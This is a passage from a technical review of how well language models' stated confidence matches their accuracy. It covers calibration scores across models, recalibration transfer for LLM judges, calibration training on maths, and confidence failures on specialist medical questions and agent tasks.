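Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows some of the models' results, along with those of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

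| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because of its Brier score, but that score also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. By ECE, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are practically tied, and the volunteer did better than both. Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models didn't always beat older ones, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

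Calibration also depended on the kind of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right far more often, so the answer options may have contained clues.

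A model's overall calibration depends partly on how many questions of each kind a test contains. With 50 questions of a kind, the standard error of a model's accuracy on that kind can be as large as 7 percentage points, so only big differences between kinds are reliable.

### Moving a correction between tasks

A recalibration map fitted on one task may make a model's written confidence less reliable on the next if that confidence is wrong by different amounts on different tasks. Afrin and Shihab, who proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee a good correction, also measured how often recalibration does this kind of harm. They used language models as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and wrote a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the other model's answer was.

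This should be easier than judging an answer without a reference. The prompt also doesn't mention probability, so some of the apparent miscalibration may come from judges giving partial marks.

Afrin and Shihab used eight tasks with 40 questions each: mathematical reasoning, multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a text, yes-or-no questions, yes-or-no questions that need several facts, summaries, code, and questions that invite common misconceptions. They tested eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters on transfers from every task to every other, for 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. Repeating these with answers from a second model added another 448. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56, for a total of 1,176.

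In each transfer, they fitted maps on 24 labelled answers from the source task and tested them on 24 from the target task. For comparison, they also fitted maps on 16 other labelled answers from the target task. The table shows the results for the first 448 transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which a map gave a worse Brier score than the judge's original numbers.

| Correction | Data used | Brier score | Harm rate |
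|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature scaling | Source labels | 0.267 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | Labels from all tasks except the target | 0.251 | 0.17 |
| Platt scaling | Source labels | 0.362 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | Source labels, unlabelled target | 0.362 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling with EM prevalence correction | Source labels, unlabelled target | 0.437 | 0.49 |
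| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | 0.243 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | 0.278 | 0.12 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasize that the harm rate was 0.09 for temperature scaling on 16 target labels but 0.34 for Platt scaling on source labels. The two setups differ in both the calibration map and the data, and most of the gap comes from the map. With temperature scaling in both cases, switching from source to target labels lowered the harm rate only from 0.13 to 0.09, well within the margin of error.

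Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its intercept is fitted to the source task's accuracy. When nearly all the source answers were right, or nearly all were wrong, the fitted slope sometimes fell almost to zero. This happened in 20% of the fits, and the resulting map gives every answer almost the same probability. If 90% of the source answers are right but only 20% of the target answers are, the map gives every target answer a probability of about 0.9, for a Brier score of about 0.65.

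Temperature scaling has no intercept, so its main effect here was to pull extreme confidence values towards 0.5. Most of the benefit carried over in these transfers, presumably because the judges were overconfident on most of the tasks. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on others, and proposes changing the model's training instead.

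The benefit of recalibration was also limited. Assigning 0.5 to every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25. The judges' original numbers scored much worse than that, and the best correction scored barely better. The judges' average AUC was only 0.61, so their numbers carried little information even after recalibration removed the false certainty.

Platt scaling on source labels seemed to do more harm to judges that started with better Brier scores, though Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive because they tested only one frontier judge. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a Brier score of 0.299, and source-fitted Platt scaling made it worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Source-fitted Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling on 16 target labels improved it by 0.052 and did not worsen it in any transfer.

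### Why weighting and the prevalence correction failed

Importance weighting had no effect on average, which could mean that the method was badly implemented or that its assumptions failed. To find out which, Afrin and Shihab created artificial shifts from the records of the 12 smaller judges, so that they knew the true probabilities. The table shows the average Brier scores. The last two columns use weighting, except under the prevalence shift, where they use the prevalence correction.

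| Shift | Platt scaling | With estimated weights or prevalence | With the true weights or prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Prevalence shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

Under the strong covariate shift, an answer had a 75% chance of being right if its score was below the median and a 25% chance if it was above. High scores were common in the source and low ones in the target. Afrin and Shihab didn't allow Platt scaling to reverse the order of the scores, so it couldn't fit this relation everywhere, and its fit depended on which cases had the most weight. Weighting worked as the theory predicts. It made no difference under the mild shift, where Platt scaling could fit the whole relation well enough, or under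 the conditional shift, where the link between score and correctness was reversed in the target.

The implementation was therefore sound, and the likely problem with real tasks was a lack of overlap between source and target questions. A simple classifier using only the questions' words could tell source from target almost perfectly (median AUC 1.0). If no source question resembles the target, all of them get similarly tiny weights, and rescaling these to average 1 makes them nearly equal. In the earlier examples a low effective sample size was the warning sign, but here it was 23.9 out of 24, which only shows that the weighting had almost no effect. Questions that share few words might still overlap in other ways, such as difficulty, but Afrin and Shihab didn't test this.

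The EM correction helped when only the prevalence of right answers had changed. On real changes of task, it was the only method whose average Brier score was worse than that of the judge's original numbers, and its harm rate rose to 0.59 with answers from the second model. EM attributes any change in the scores to a change in prevalence, as in the example of the new scanner that looked like an epidemic, but judges may use the scale differently for code than for summaries.

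### A certificate that can only reject

Before deployment, a team might want to know whether a map will fail on a new task. One tempting sign is a large difference in accuracy between the two tasks. Afrin and Shihab show what this difference can prove. In any environment, the calibration error is at least the difference between the accuracy and the average confidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average but not in the calibration error. It follows that

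target calibration error ≥ difference in accuracy − difference in average confidence − |accuracy − average confidence| in the source.

Suppose a judge marks answers that are 80% right in the source and 50% right in the target, and its average recalibrated confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Then the calibration error in the target is at least 0.30 − 0.05 − 0 = 0.25. If the average confidence had also fallen to 0.50, the bound would be zero.

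The accuracy difference alone was a poor predictor of the effect of Platt scaling in the experiments. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 with answers from the second model. It would have looked stronger, at 0.44, if Afrin and Shihab had used the same labels to measure both the accuracy and the effect. The judge's original Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better predictor of the Brier score after correction.

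To turn the bound into a test, they replace the true averages with sample averages and subtract 4ε for the source sample and 2ε for the target sample, where

ε = √(log(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n)).

Here K is the number of maps under test, n is the number of labels in that sample, and δ is the accepted chance of error. If the result still exceeds a chosen tolerance, the map fails with a certainty of at least 1 − δ, but a map that doesn't fail may still be bad.

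With six maps, δ = 0.05 and 16 labels from each task, ε is 0.44 and the total subtracted is about 2.7. Accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so the test can't reject any map, and it rejected none in 2,688 real checks. Someone with 16 labels would do better to fit a temperature. With a tolerance of 0.10, the test can reject a map only when each sample has more than 140 labels. In simulations the bound never exceeded the true error, but even with 1,024 labels per task the test rejected only 13% of the maps that were too badly calibrated.

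Each transfer has only 24 test answers, and the 448 main transfers reuse the same 64 combinations of judge and task. For summaries and misconceptions, the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, and a small language model labeled the borderline cases. One judge gave no usable number in 21% of cases, and Afrin and Shihab scored these as 0.5. Their main conclusions held across ten different splits of the data and two rewordings of the prompt.

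### Training for calibration on maths

Instead of correcting the numbers afterwards, developers can train a model to write better ones. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, did this with reinforcement learning on maths problems, for one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 30 billion. The model writes one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after its answer. During training it attempts each problem several times, and the rewards for confidence are

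- before reasoning: 1 − (confidence − share of attempts that are right)²
- after answering: 1 − (confidence − c)², where c is 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it isn't.

Both are versions of the Brier score, so the model gets the most reward by reporting the true probability. A separate reward for right answers keeps the model from scoring well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

They then tested the second confidence on other maths problems and on three new tasks: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong). The table compares the ECE with that of models trained only to give right answers.

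| Test | 7B, right answers only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, right answers only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Calibration training on maths clearly helped on every new task, but errors on the new tasks were about 3 to 18 times as large as on maths, except for the larger model on GPQA. The maths results look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths problems to choose which version of each model to test.

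On SimpleQA, about 5% of the answers were right. Stating a confidence of 0.05 for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, while the 7B model scored 0.163. On GPQA, the 7B model's ECE was fairly low, but its Brier score of 0.246 was still slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy of 38%. The 30B model scored 0.205 on GPQA, better than the 0.244 it would have got by always stating its own average accuracy.

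Matching each reward to its position seems to matter more on new tasks than on familiar ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model's ECE on maths fell slightly, to 0.024, but both models' ECE rose on all three new tasks. The 30B model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognize difficult kinds of questions by stating its confidence before reasoning, but they haven't tested this directly.

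### When the ranking fails too

Recalibration assumes that a model's confidence at least separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) found medical questions where it doesn't. They studied systems that look up medical texts only when the model is unsure, with Qwen2.5-32B as the main model. They measured its confidence as the gap between the token probabilities of its two most likely options.

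| Test (500 questions each) | Accuracy without texts | Accuracy with texts | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Looking up texts helped most on the specialist questions, but the model's confidence on these questions was no better than chance at identifying its wrong answers. She and colleagues tested five measures of confidence on a sample of 200 of them. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUC of 0.52. Written confidence and three measures based on token probabilities all scored about 0.39, so the model tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong. Five corrections to the signal, including density ratios, reached at most 0.507 on the full set. The best policy for these questions was to look up texts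 every time.

She and colleagues describe a high AUC as good calibration, but AUC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and they don't report calibration errors. Recalibrating with labels from the specialist exam could lower the model's confidence to about 15%, matching its accuracy there, but it couldn't fix a random ranking of answers by confidence.

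They repeated the test with the written confidence of five newer and much larger models, on 200 questions from each exam. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest AUC on the specialist questions, 0.614, down from 0.869 on the licensing exam. GLM-5.1's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.538, and MiniMax-M2.5's from 0.815 to 0.532. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, had AUCs close to chance even on the licensing exam. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only about eight of the 200 licensing questions wrong, so its AUC on them has a standard error of roughly 0.1.

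### The strongest models of 2026

Reports on new models often include how frequently a model guesses. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic writes that the model declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gives both more right and more wrong answers. How often a model guesses is a different property from calibration. Suppose two models each face 40 questions they can't reliably answer. One answers all 40 with a stated confidence of 0.1 and gets 4 right, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it guesses every time. The other declines 30 and answers 10 with a stated confidence of 0.95, but gets only 1 right, so its confidence is far more misleading even though it guesses less.

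Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured stated confidence directly by asking leading models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition, the model's folder contained only the documents it needed, and in the other it also contained many irrelevant ones. The table covers the answers that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

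| Model | Folder | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Needed documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | All documents | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Needed documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | All documents | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by about the same amount in both conditions. In Wald and colleagues' terms, it was close to invariant but not calibrated, so one correction from 98% to 82% would work for both. But it gave nearly all its answers almost the same confidence, so the correction still wouldn't help identify which ones to check. Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. At this level, it was well calibrated with the needed documents and perhaps slightly overconfident with all of them, though the 6-point drop in accuracy is within sampling error.

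The grader sometimes marked a right answer wrong because of a date format or an abbreviation, which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. Across all six models with the full folder, 72% of the answers marked wrong that included a stated confidence put it at 80% or higher. Provisionally corrected scoring lowered this share to about 50%.

Models can also state their confidence before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested this on two sets of computer tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The models were GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and two small models with 9 billion parameters.

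| Model | Success, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Success, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models were overconfident on both sets. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. However, the models' predictions reflected most of the extra difficulty of the harder set. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 24 percentage points and its average prediction by about 22, so correcting for its average overconfidence on the easier set would have left its average prediction only about 2 points too high on the harder one.
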